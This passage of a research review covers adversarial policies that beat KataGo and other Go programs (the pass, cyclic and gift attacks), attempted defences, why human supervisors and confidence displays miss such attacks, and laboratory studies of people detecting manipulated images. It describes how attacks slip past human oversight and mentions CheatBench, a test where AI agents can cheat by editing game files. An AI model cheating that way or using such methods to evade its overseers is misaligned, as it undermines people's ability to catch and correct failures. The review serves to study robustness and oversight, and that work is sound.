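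That restriction separates the work from an attack by Lan and colleagues (2022). Lan's team added two chosen moves to a position and made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits, although the extra moves barely changed who was winning. The altered position is an adversarial example that no opponent could produce by playing. Wang and colleagues point out that someone able to force moves on KataGo could simply make it resign.

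### The pass attack

The first adversary this training produced claims one corner of the board and leaves stray stones around the rest. KataGo surrounds the larger area, where the stray stones cannot survive, and passes. The adversary passes too, which ends the game. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the adversary scores its corner, but KataGo gets nothing for empty points that also border the adversary's stray stones.

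The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's Latest network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack depended on the victim hardly looking ahead. When the victim searched with just 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% using its usual search, though a more exact and compute-intensive search kept it at 88%.

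It is fair to object that this exploits a scoring convention, because two people finishing the same game would normally remove the stray stones and give KataGo the win. But KataGo's developers had trained and configured it for Tromp–Taylor rules, under which passing early was a mistake.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that prevents KataGo from passing until passing can no longer affect the result. The patched program was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits, and it beat the pass adversary in all 1,000 of their games.

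### The cyclic attack

Repeating the training against the patched program produced a different adversary. It builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network underestimates the danger to the ring, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save it. The adversary captures the whole ring, often dozens of stones, and KataGo cannot recover.

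This attack works under any scoring rules and against a victim that searches. The table shows the results against Latest without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search clearly helps KataGo, but at 10 million visits a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. That setting was tested in only 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, and the gap between the last two rows may be partly luck. The adversary used 600 visits throughout, and giving it more did not help.

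The cyclic adversary took much more computing power to train than the pass adversary. It used 2,223 GPU-days, which is about three weeks on 100 chips and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. With that much computing power, an attacker might in principle have used a more efficient method to train a better Go player, which would not have revealed a blind spot. Wang and colleagues ruled this out by showing that amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

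For most of a losing game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. A supervisor who relied on that estimate would have had little warning before the game was lost.

To see where the network goes wrong, the researchers compared its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one with a broken ring. The activity was fairly similar through the 25th layer, but a few channels (separate streams of information within a layer) diverged sharply at the 26th. A later KataGo network, which had trained on cyclic positions, differed from Latest in much the same channels. These results suggest a specific fault in how the network represents rings, but they do not explain how the fault arose.

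At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues (2022) used a closely related method to attack a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games without search and 65% at 800 visits. In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain beyond the result of perfect play. Nobody can calculate it for a game as large as Go, but an adversary's success sets a minimum for it. An adversary's failure is much weaker evidence, because a better adversary may exist.

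### Transfer to other programs

An attacker may not have a copy of the victim, so Wang and colleagues also ran the cyclic adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

These low rates don't show that the programs lack the blind spot. During these games, the adversary predicted KataGo's replies while playing against other programs. A Go expert on the team who had studied the adversary's games also beat Leela Zero with the same strategy, which suggests that the automated attack failed mainly because it was tuned to KataGo. Other players have since used cyclic attacks by hand on several more top programs. Automatic transfer rates are therefore a poor measure of how safe a program is when its developers keep it private.

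### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players sent in new examples. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network playing with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings.

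Tseng and colleagues studied whether a more determined defence would succeed. They considered Go a favourable case for defenders because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the programs are already far better than people, and defenders knew which attack to prepare for. They wanted a program that would not make blunders a person could easily avoid, and that an adversary trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

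In the first defence, Wu gave networks more than twice as much training on attack positions as the May 2023 network had received. These networks never lost to the original adversary, but further training brought its win rate back up to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defended program. The rate depends on the network and on how much it searches. Tseng and colleagues' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives 65% against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Wu added examples of that attack to the training data in February 2024. A further adversary, which used a larger, oblong ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

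The same experiments found another weakness, unrelated to rings. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier board position, and the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would break this rule. As a result, one of the adversary's doomed groups survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input marking the moves that the rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues consider enough for superhuman play, but it became less effective when KataGo searched more.

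The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trained until it could handle the current adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. While defending, the victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to maintain its skill at normal Go. It soon won more than 95% of games against each new adversary at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones.

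The defended KataGo was still vulnerable to new attacks. The adversary from the final round beat the final victim in 42% of games at a search budget of 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the earlier victims. Training it took less than 5% of the victim's total computing power, and it won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits, however, it won only 4%, and more training did not help. The defence therefore helped somewhat, since the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search budgets.

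The third defence replaced the network's design. KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable used, or probably used, convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Information from one side of the board therefore passes through many layers before it reaches the other. In a vision transformer, each point can draw on information from the whole board at once. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program of this kind entirely through self-play. They estimated that it reached top human level at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A newly fine-tuned cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against such a network, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

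| Defence | New attacker | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on attack positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, large ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
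| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The computing figures can make the attacker's job look easier than it was, because they compare one adversary with all the computing power used for the victim, including its original training. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Fixing a known weakness takes comparatively little computing power, but the attacker needs only one new weakness, and the defender cannot tell how many remain.

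### Why the blind spot exists

Wu suggested an explanation in a 2023 comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. A convolutional network can estimate whether a group is safe by passing liberty counts from each stone to its neighbours. A simple rule of this kind gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of cases, so training rarely pushes the network to learn a better one. If the group forms a ring, the count can travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident that this general idea was right and that both the network's design and the scarcity of rings in the training games were to blame.

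The vision transformer result counts against the first half of that explanation. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent that shares the program's misjudgement will never exploit it.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence that a network's design still affects its vulnerability. The researchers trained two small networks, one purely convolutional and one combining convolutional and transformer layers, on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against the original cyclic adversary, from 24 starting positions that already contained a ring pattern. The convolutional network lost to the attack about 70% of the time and the mixed one about 24%.

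That is a large improvement, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and Wu's early fix had also looked good until someone trained a new adversary against it. The convolutional network had learned from human games rather than self-play and was still badly vulnerable, so self-play can't be the whole cause. A scarcity of relevant training examples would fit all of these results, since rings that matter are presumably rare in human games too.

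The attacks are also more alike than their names suggest. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Tseng and colleagues' summary of their work, Wu pointed out that the attacks on the vision transformer and the nine-round victim both still targeted cyclic groups. A human novice can learn one rule that covers all of these attacks, whereas the programs seem to have learned each variety separately.

### Where KataGo stands in 2026

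In 2026, KataGo's developers released their own transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that they give significantly stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread complicated fights less often, but it does not mention rings. The most recent published win rates for a newly trained adversary still appear to be those Tseng and colleagues obtained against the May 2024 network. Better general play is not much reassurance, because Latest was already superhuman when it lost 97% of its games. Transformers may help, as they did for Ju and colleagues, but measuring how much would require training a new adversary against these networks.

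Older versions also stay in use after a new release. *CheatBench*, a September 2026 test of whether AI agents cheat, has them play Go against KataGo running one of its established convolutional networks. The agents could win by finding a weakness in KataGo's play, but they can also edit the game's files, which is a more direct way to manipulate an opponent.

In a widely reported match in July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), KataGo had to move within 20 seconds while Shin had five hours for the game, and KataGo had previously beaten professionals overwhelmingly at that handicap. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fighting and built up secure territory. Because he won with good conventional Go and a generous handicap, rather than an adversarial policy,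 the match provides little evidence about KataGo's blind spots.

### Exploiting other game-playing agents

Researchers have since looked for similar weaknesses in agents for other games. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) searched for situations that TiZero, a strong agent for a football video game, handles badly. The method divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. It repeatedly alters the starting situations and keeps those in which some other agent would outperform TiZero by the widest margin. The resulting map of weaknesses includes one involving the offside rule. KataGo's attackers, by contrast, had to find a way to reach its weak spot from an empty board.

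In games where players benefit from working together, an adversary can ruin the result just by refusing to take part, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore restricts the adversary to rational behaviour. In a coin-collecting game, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored 4.6 with such an adversary, because it had come to rely on others moving around it clockwise. This habit is harmless when every partner shares it, much as KataGo's error about rings rarely mattered in games against itself.

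Some attacks assume more power than any opponent has. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, let the attacker remove legal moves from the victim's options before it chose, as might happen if someone disabled part of a machine. Well-chosen interference did much more damage than random faults. In the largest of several simplified poker games, removing moves at random increased the victim's average loss from 0.09 to 0.63 per hand, while a trained attacker increased it to 3.00. Victims did not recover when they kept training under the attack. Because the games were small and the attacker controlled the environment, the results do not show that ordinary opponents could do the same to a strong poker program.

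Wang and colleagues suggested that training methods other than self-play might protect programs better, especially methods that aim directly at an equilibrium. Researchers have used these to build strong programs for poker and Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. Obscuro looks for equilibrium play instead of exploiting particular opponents. This should limit what an opponent can gain on average, to the extent that its play comes close to an equilibrium.

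Obscuro can lose individual games of Fog of War chess because pieces are hidden and even the best move is sometimes a gamble. The paper describes a short sequence of moves that gives any player, however weak, some chance of beating it. When a superhuman Go program loses to a player whom amateurs can beat, it has almost certainly met an exploit. A single loss in Fog of War chess may just be bad luck, so an observer would need many games to tell whether the program was being exploited.

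## Game records: what a person watching would see

A supervisor sees the same Go board as the program, so game records show what a person could have noticed, and when. An expert player on Wang and colleagues' team wrote a commentary on one game that the cyclic adversary won. KataGo played black, searched with 1,600 visits per move, and used the patch that prevents early passing.

### One game, move by move

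The adversary plays poor, unconventional moves from the start. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%, and the commentator agrees that a strong human player would have a large advantage in the same position. At this stage a supervisor sees a weak opponent falling behind.

At move 20, the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. The group is dead by normal judgement, meaning it can't avoid capture. Elsewhere the adversary stays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. The commentator suspects this helps the adversary later, because KataGo becomes so strong in the centre that it leaves many of the adversary's moves there unanswered.

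At move 74, the adversary begins to use its dead-looking stones. It leads KataGo into forming a ring and gradually surrounds that ring over more than 100 moves. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, the forum post under which David Wu explained the blind spot, reports that while KataGo neglects the ring, it often plays the small, slack moves that Go programs make when they are far ahead. A supervisor could easily mistake this neglect for a winning program's normal style.

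Until the adversary plays move 189, KataGo can save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. The commentator says anyone at KataGo's usual level would find such a move trivial, and even a person who had played for a few months or less might find one. Move 189 removes the last way to save the ring, and KataGo has no chance of recovering in the 109 moves that follow.

The supervisor therefore had 115 moves to step in, from the start of the encirclement to its completion. That is more time than most emergencies allow, but the supervisor had no reason to look at that part of the board.

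### What the confidence display showed

A person watching would not have found that reason in KataGo's estimated chance of winning, because it typically stays above 99% and often drops only one move before the capture.

In the annotated game, KataGo had a winning position until move 189, provided that it defended the ring. The high estimate was therefore reasonable for a competent player in that position, but it was a very poor forecast of what KataGo would do.

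The estimate also changes too late to serve as an alarm. Wang and colleagues took two samples of 25 games that the adversary won and found the last move with which KataGo could have saved each game. On average, that move came 8.4 moves before the capture when KataGo used 10 million visits, and 6.4 moves before it when KataGo searched far less. An alarm one move before the capture would have come after the last chance to save the ring.

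In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled. In one game the researchers picked at random, the swings came between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which the players took turns capturing single stones. A supervisor might treat such swings as a warning, but would also need to know how often the estimate swings in ordinary close games.

A supervisor could have KataGo search longer before it moves, but this does not always correct its mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested longer searches on ten positions from games against an earlier, weaker version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win, and with 1,600 visits it had chosen a losing move every time. With 500,000 visits it chose a winning move in eight of the ten. More search helped less against the fully trained adversary. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still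 chose a losing move after 1 billion.

A second program would not have been a reliable check either. In the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu reported running three other programs, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, on test positions with rings, and all three badly misjudged the positions in the same way as KataGo. A supervisor who saw four strong programs agree would have felt more confident, even though they agreed because they shared a weakness.

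The adversary's own estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. A network trained on such positions can apparently judge them better, but a supervisor would have one only if somebody had already found the attack.

### People playing against the adversary, and as the adversary

*Human games*, a results page on Wang and colleagues' project site, shows that a team member who is a novice at Go easily beat both adversaries. The novice won by 65.5 and 36.5 points against the cyclic adversary and by more than 250 points in each of two games against the pass adversary.

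For a month, the team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS, an online Go server. It played over 2,300 games and reached a rank of around 17 kyu, a novice's level. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it predicted that people would move as KataGo does. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

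Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned to copy the attack and used it on several programs without help from a computer.

| Pelrine's opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, then the strongest bot available on KGS | Won 14 of 15 games |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 or 9 extra stones at the start | Won at every handicap |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 games |
| KataGo and Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Beat both |

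In the one loss to JBXKata005, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Nine extra stones are enough for a professional to beat any opponent almost every time.

These games show that the attack is a strategy a person can understand, not just a sequence of moves that happens to beat one network. They leave open whether a person would recognise it without having studied it first.

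### Avoiding a blunder and catching one

Tseng and colleagues write that an amateur can make the right decisions against the attacks they studied virtually 100% of the time. Against most of the cyclic attacks, the amateur would capture the stones inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. This suggests that an amateur in charge of KataGo would have prevented its losses, though Tseng and colleagues do not quite say so.

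But that claim applies only to a particular test. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if no person of ordinary skill could consistently do substantially better by taking over some of its decisions, with an all-knowing observer choosing when the person takes over. They explain that people choosing for themselves, without hindsight, would need either to anticipate the program's failures or to play better than it in every situation. They consider the first unrealistic in many cases, and the second is impossible if the program is sometimes superhuman.

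The test therefore resembles a puzzle in a Go book, where the reader knows from the caption that there is something to find. A supervisor, by contrast, has to find the right moment among hundreds of moves, most of which need no correction. The commentator on the annotated game also knew there was something to find, as well as how the attack worked and who had won.

Beginners may also avoid the trap without seeing it. Tseng and colleagues note that some beginners rush to capture stones that are already doomed, which wastes moves but can remove the stones an adversary would need later. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in an early, weak version of KataGo. Partway through training, their adversary was using a forerunner of the cyclic attack and consistently beating stronger versions, while its win rate against the weak one fell. The weak version made many defensive moves, whether or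 not it needed them, and some happened to save the group under attack. This protection comes from playing cautiously, so someone who only watches gets no benefit from it unless they would also overrule the program out of caution.

The odd opening moves are a poor warning sign because harmless players make them too. The adversary's play is extremely unusual compared with games between experts, but a bot on a public server regularly plays beginners, so an opponent who plays at about 17 kyu and falls far behind is ordinary there.

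A supervisor who is weaker than KataGo will usually be wrong when they disagree with it. Suppose that 1 game in 1,000 contains a cyclic attack, and that the supervisor always spots it but also wrongly thinks a large group is in danger in 2% of the other games. In 1,000 games, the supervisor would overrule KataGo about 21 times and be right once. Deferring to KataGo is therefore sensible, but it also allows the attack to succeed.

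In Go, though, 20 needless interventions might be acceptable. A wasted defensive move does little harm when the program is far ahead, and the cyclic attack lets KataGo get far ahead. A supervisor could simply play safe once the lead is large, without diagnosing anything. This policy would do more harm in close games, and it wouldn't help a supervisor who can only stop the system.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues put supervisors in charge of live games, so their work doesn't measure how often supervisors would catch an attack or raise a false alarm. A direct test would mix attacked games with ordinary ones, including games against honest beginners. The supervisors would vary in playing strength, only some would be told about the attack, and all could overrule a move at any time. So far, the Go evidence shows that the saving moves were visible and easy, but not how often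 a supervisor would have played them.

### One blunder and a blind spot

A supervisor who catches KataGo neglecting a ring has found one bad move. To discover a blind spot, they would have to show that KataGo misjudges rings in general, and they would see the danger only if they realised that an opponent can create rings on purpose.

Enthusiasts and professionals had played and analysed with KataGo since 2019 without making that discovery, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of their attacks before. According to Wu, a notable case of such a ring comes up only every few years in top professional play, and usually makes the Go news. Someone may have seen a program misjudge one, but a single strange loss gives little reason to suspect a pattern.

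Users had found other weaknesses. Go programs used to misread ladders, chains of forced moves that run diagonally across the board, and they mishandled an intricate opening known as the Flying Dagger. KataGo's developers addressed these problems by giving the network the results of a separate ladder calculation and adding many variations of the opening to its training. Both situations come up in ordinary games, so people had many chances to notice the mistakes. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the pass attack may have stayed hidden for years because it did not affect games against people. An attacker can search for faults that ordinary games don't expose.

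Game results can also hide a blind spot. Wang and colleagues' expert examined ten games that the cyclic adversary lost to KataGo. In every one, the adversary had set up a ring or a ring with one stone missing, but a supervisor reading only the results would not have known this. In four games, the adversary could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but didn't. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that a program might play anyway to finish a won game.

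Establishing the cause of a misjudgement takes experiments. Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed ring but the stones inside remained trapped, and KataGo stopped misjudging them. Tseng and colleagues did the same with their vision transformer, on a small board where Black was winning. The program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average with the ring intact, and 1.7% after they swapped one stone to break it. A reviewer with saved games and access to the program can run this kind of test, but a person supervising a live game can't rearrange the board.

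Even experts may understand an attack only in part. Pelrine later tried to copy the attacks that Tseng and colleagues had trained against improved versions of KataGo. He succeeded with one on his third attempt but needed more than 20 attempts for another, even though he had studied the records and carefully reproduced the shapes. Tseng and colleagues concede that this attack may contain some element they did not find.

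Supervision becomes much easier once somebody has identified a blind spot. The supervisor no longer has to outplay KataGo and can watch for rings around enemy stones instead. But watching for rings covers only what people already know about, and would not have helped against the gift attack, which involves no ring.

### The dispute over the pass attack

Anyone who looks at the end of the annotated game can agree that KataGo blundered. But people argued about the pass attack because they disagreed about what KataGo was supposed to be doing.

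KataGo loses to the pass attack because it passes too early under Tromp–Taylor scoring, which counts the adversary's stray stones. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a forum discussion of the result, several Go players objected that KataGo had won by the rules people use. One argued that KataGo was playing a different game from its opponent, then checked the training rules and withdrew the objection.

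In training, KataGo did not have to capture stray enemy stones inside its territory if its own surrounding stones were completely safe, meaning that no number of enemy moves in a row could capture them. In the published example, the surrounding stones were not that safe, so KataGo had passed in a lost position that looked very much like a won one. Wang and colleagues add that the network receives the scoring rules as part of its input, and that they had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early to suit human opponents.

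Some commenters still saw no fault. One pointed out that the developers had built KataGo for people to use, not for matches against other programs, and that it had behaved as its users would want. Another called the network's misjudgement "either a bug or a feature", depending on what KataGo is for.

A person watching could not have told from the confidence display that KataGo was about to lose. In 250 games against the pass adversary, KataGo's Latest network passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. It was far ahead as a human would score the board, but under the rules in force it was about to lose by an average of 86 points.

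Two supervisors watching the same game could have disagreed about whether to let KataGo pass. One who thought KataGo's job was to give people a pleasant game would have allowed it, while one who knew that Tromp–Taylor scoring applied would have stopped it. They could not have settled this through skill at Go, because the right decision depends on what the system's owner wants from it and which rules decide the result.

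The purpose also matters when choosing a remedy. Wang and colleagues' patch stopped the attack, but it makes KataGo play on when the game is clearly over, which frustrates human opponents. It also created a new weakness. Sometimes the two sides reach a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. In one such position, the unpatched KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version has to play, loses its stones and loses the game by 25.5 points. Another adversary learned to set up this situation repeatedly. A supervisor who responded to the pass attack by overruling every early pass would have made the same mistake as the patch.

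## Laboratory experiments: people shown manipulated images and text

Unlike the Go studies, some experiments have directly measured what people notice by showing them altered pictures and sentences and counting their answers. Reported detection rates for altered images range from 4% to 99%. Much of that variation comes from how the attacker altered the image, what participants could compare it with and what the researchers asked.

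### What a comparison image adds

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 20 published attacks on six image datasets and asked computer science students at three institutions to find the altered pictures. Ten of the attacks produce adversarial examples for an ordinary model. The other ten are backdoors, in which the attacker tampers with the model or its training data so that it misjudges any image containing a particular trigger, such as a small square.

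The students returned 1,526 questionnaires, which came in three versions and had 20 items each. In one version, students saw pairs of images side by side and said whether the two looked identical. A tenth of the pairs were identical, and the rest showed an original beside an altered copy. In another, students saw three clean images from the same collection and then judged 20 other images as benign or suspicious. In the third, they made the same judgement without seeing any clean examples.

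| | Original alongside | Three clean examples | Nothing to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images flagged, all attacks | 75.9% | 62.2% | 67.9% |
| Square patch | 98.9% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Instagram colour filter | 98.6% | 33–39% | 33–39% |
| Slight warping of the whole image | 28.5% | 17.8% | 32.6% |
| Clean images wrongly flagged | 5.2% | 12.5% | 23.7% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*), from the overall rates | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

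The colour filter is obvious beside the original but looks normal on its own, because many genuine photographs have filters. The warping is hard to see even beside the original, while the square is easy to see with or without the original for comparison.

Students flagged more altered images with no examples than with three, but they also flagged nearly twice as many clean images, and their sensitivity fell. Liu and colleagues take the first result as evidence against the common claim that adversarial examples easily escape people who don't know the image collection, but the students had become more suspicious, not better at telling altered images from clean ones. The *d′* of 2.3 in the first column is not strictly comparable with the others, because that task was to spot any difference between two pictures, while the others were to judge whether a single picture was suspicious.

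The examples help more when the clean images look strange. One collection consists of handwritten digits pasted over scraps of photographs. Students wrongly flagged 48.8% of its clean images without examples and 30.3% after seeing three. With ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, they wrongly flagged fewer than 5.5% in every version. Noise is also harder to see in a busy photograph than against a clear sky or a white wall.

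A supervisor will rarely have the original image, and one who has a trusted copy can use a computer to compare the two files and find every changed pixel. Experiments that don't show participants the original are therefore closer to a supervisor's job, especially with live data such as a drone's video feed.

The students spent a median of 91 seconds on 20 pairs and 66 seconds on 20 single images with examples, or three to five seconds per item, so they might have found more by looking more closely. The researchers had first tried Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave up after 200 questionnaires because workers reported a difference about half the time, whether the two pictures were identical or completely unrelated. Other studies that recruit online need good checks for the same reason.

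### Attacks designed to escape notice

People detected patches at high rates in *Hide and Seek*, but some patches are harder to notice. *IAP* (2025) describes an attack that chooses a patch's position and colours so that people will overlook it. In its user study, 28 people with a background in machine learning, most of them familiar with adversarial examples, each compared 20 pairs of clean and altered images. For each pair, they said whether the left image, the right image, both or neither had been altered. Even with the original alongside, they identified the new patches only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for an older kind of patch. The study included no pairs of two clean images, so it did not measure a false-alarm rate.

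Attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image usually cap how much any pixel can change on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Most of the noise attacks in *Hide and Seek* had a cap of about 8, and students who had seen clean examples flagged 49% of the adversarial examples made with noise. A newer attack, aimed at models that handle both images and text, appears to be harder to see. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that people who knew they were looking for altered images flagged 42% of them at a cap of 16 and 27.4% at a cap of 8. Half of the 50 images in each test were altered. The paper concludes that 58% pass human inspection at the higher cap, but the share of altered images flagged doesn't by itself show whether people did better than guessing. People also wrongly flagged more clean images at the lower cap.

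The same paper compares four attacks. Ten people each looked at 40 images, were told that exactly half were altered, and picked the 20 most suspicious. In fact, all 40 were altered, ten by each attack. People picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the remaining two. Because each person had to pick half the images, these rates must average 50% however well people can see the changes, so they rank the attacks by how suspicious their images looked but are not detection rates.

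In an image scaling attack, the attacker hides a second picture that appears only when software shrinks the image, as many systems do before passing it to a model. A supervisor who opens the full-size file therefore sees something different from what the model receives. *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* (2024) reports a ten-image quiz with three attacked images. About 57% of answers on the attacked images were correct, and 37% of answers on the clean images were false alarms. If these are ordinary hit and false-alarm rates, sensitivity (*d′*) is only about 0.5.

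Other attacks recolour parts of a photograph or redraw it with an image generator, with no cap on how much the pixels change. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had too few participants or checks to support the inventors' frequent claim that people cannot see these changes. It tested six such attacks on 346 people. Each person rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs, without seeing the originals, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

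Real photographs averaged between 0.6 and 1.0 across the six experiments, and altered ones between −0.5 and −1.7, so people on average noticed each of the six attacks. The attack people found hardest to notice fooled the target model on only 8% of attempts, while the most conspicuous one fooled it on 92%. The researchers had chosen a model trained to resist small changes, so the attacks probably had to make larger ones.

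The participants were also better than average at this task, since the study admitted only people who picked the modified image in at least five of six practice pairs. Of the 599 people invited, 117 failed that test. Even so, the two attacks whose altered images were rated closest to the real ones made participants doubt the real photographs too. Average ratings for the real photographs fell from about 0.9 or 1.0 to 0.6 and 0.7, and the session took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. A subtle attack may therefore also make a supervisor slower and less confident when judging clean inputs.

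### Whether the perturbations sway people

Faint noise can make a neural network call a cat a dog. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether it has a similar effect on people. They showed 38 people photographs for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashing random patterns to interrupt the brain's processing of the image. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The researchers had designed the noise to fool ten networks at once, after passing each network's input through a filter that imitates the blur of human vision. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which made it visible, but someone with time to look would still see the right animal.

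People made more mistakes on these images than on clean ones. To check that the noise was not just making the pictures harder to see, the researchers also tried adding it upside down. The flipped noise was just as strong but had hardly any effect on networks, and people made fewer mistakes with it than with the original noise. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane with noise that pushes networks towards "dog", and the choices would be "cat" and "dog". People picked the answer that the noise pushed networks towards more often than chance.

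Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the images fool people only when time is short. Their evidence that people with more time are not fooled was informal. They invited readers to look at the pictures, and asked 13 people by email about images they could study for as long as they liked.

A later paper, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, casts some doubt on it. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from the same 38 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence on brief viewing. In those data, adversarial noise raised the error rate by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points compared with flipped noise. The researchers then gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. These people still misclassified 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. Part of this difference may arise because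 such strong noise covers details that people need.

Weaker noise still has a tiny effect. In three further experiments with about 390 people each, Veerabadran and colleagues used caps from 2 to 16 and set no time limit. Participants saw two versions of one picture and chose the one that looked more like a given category. For example, both might show an omelette, with noise pushing networks towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other. People chose the "cat" version slightly more often than the "truck" version when asked which looked more like a cat, and the reverse when asked about trucks, so they were not just choosing the clearer picture.

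At the lowest cap on the noise, people picked the version with the matching noise on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that had not been used to design the noise did so on 85.3%. People also made relatively few mistakes when naming single images with a cap of 16. Noise this weak can shift the average response of hundreds of people, but it would seldom make one operator mistake a car park for a landing pad.

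*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) states that perturbations that fool networks do not fool people. That is a fair description of how people name ordinary images when they have time. It only appears to contradict the results of Veerabadran and colleagues, who measured a much smaller effect than being fooled, a slight bias in a forced choice.

None of these experiments varied how long people had to look for tampering. They show how brief viewing affects people's ability to name a picture, but not how much extra time would help a supervisor notice that the picture had been altered.

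### Guessing the machine's answer

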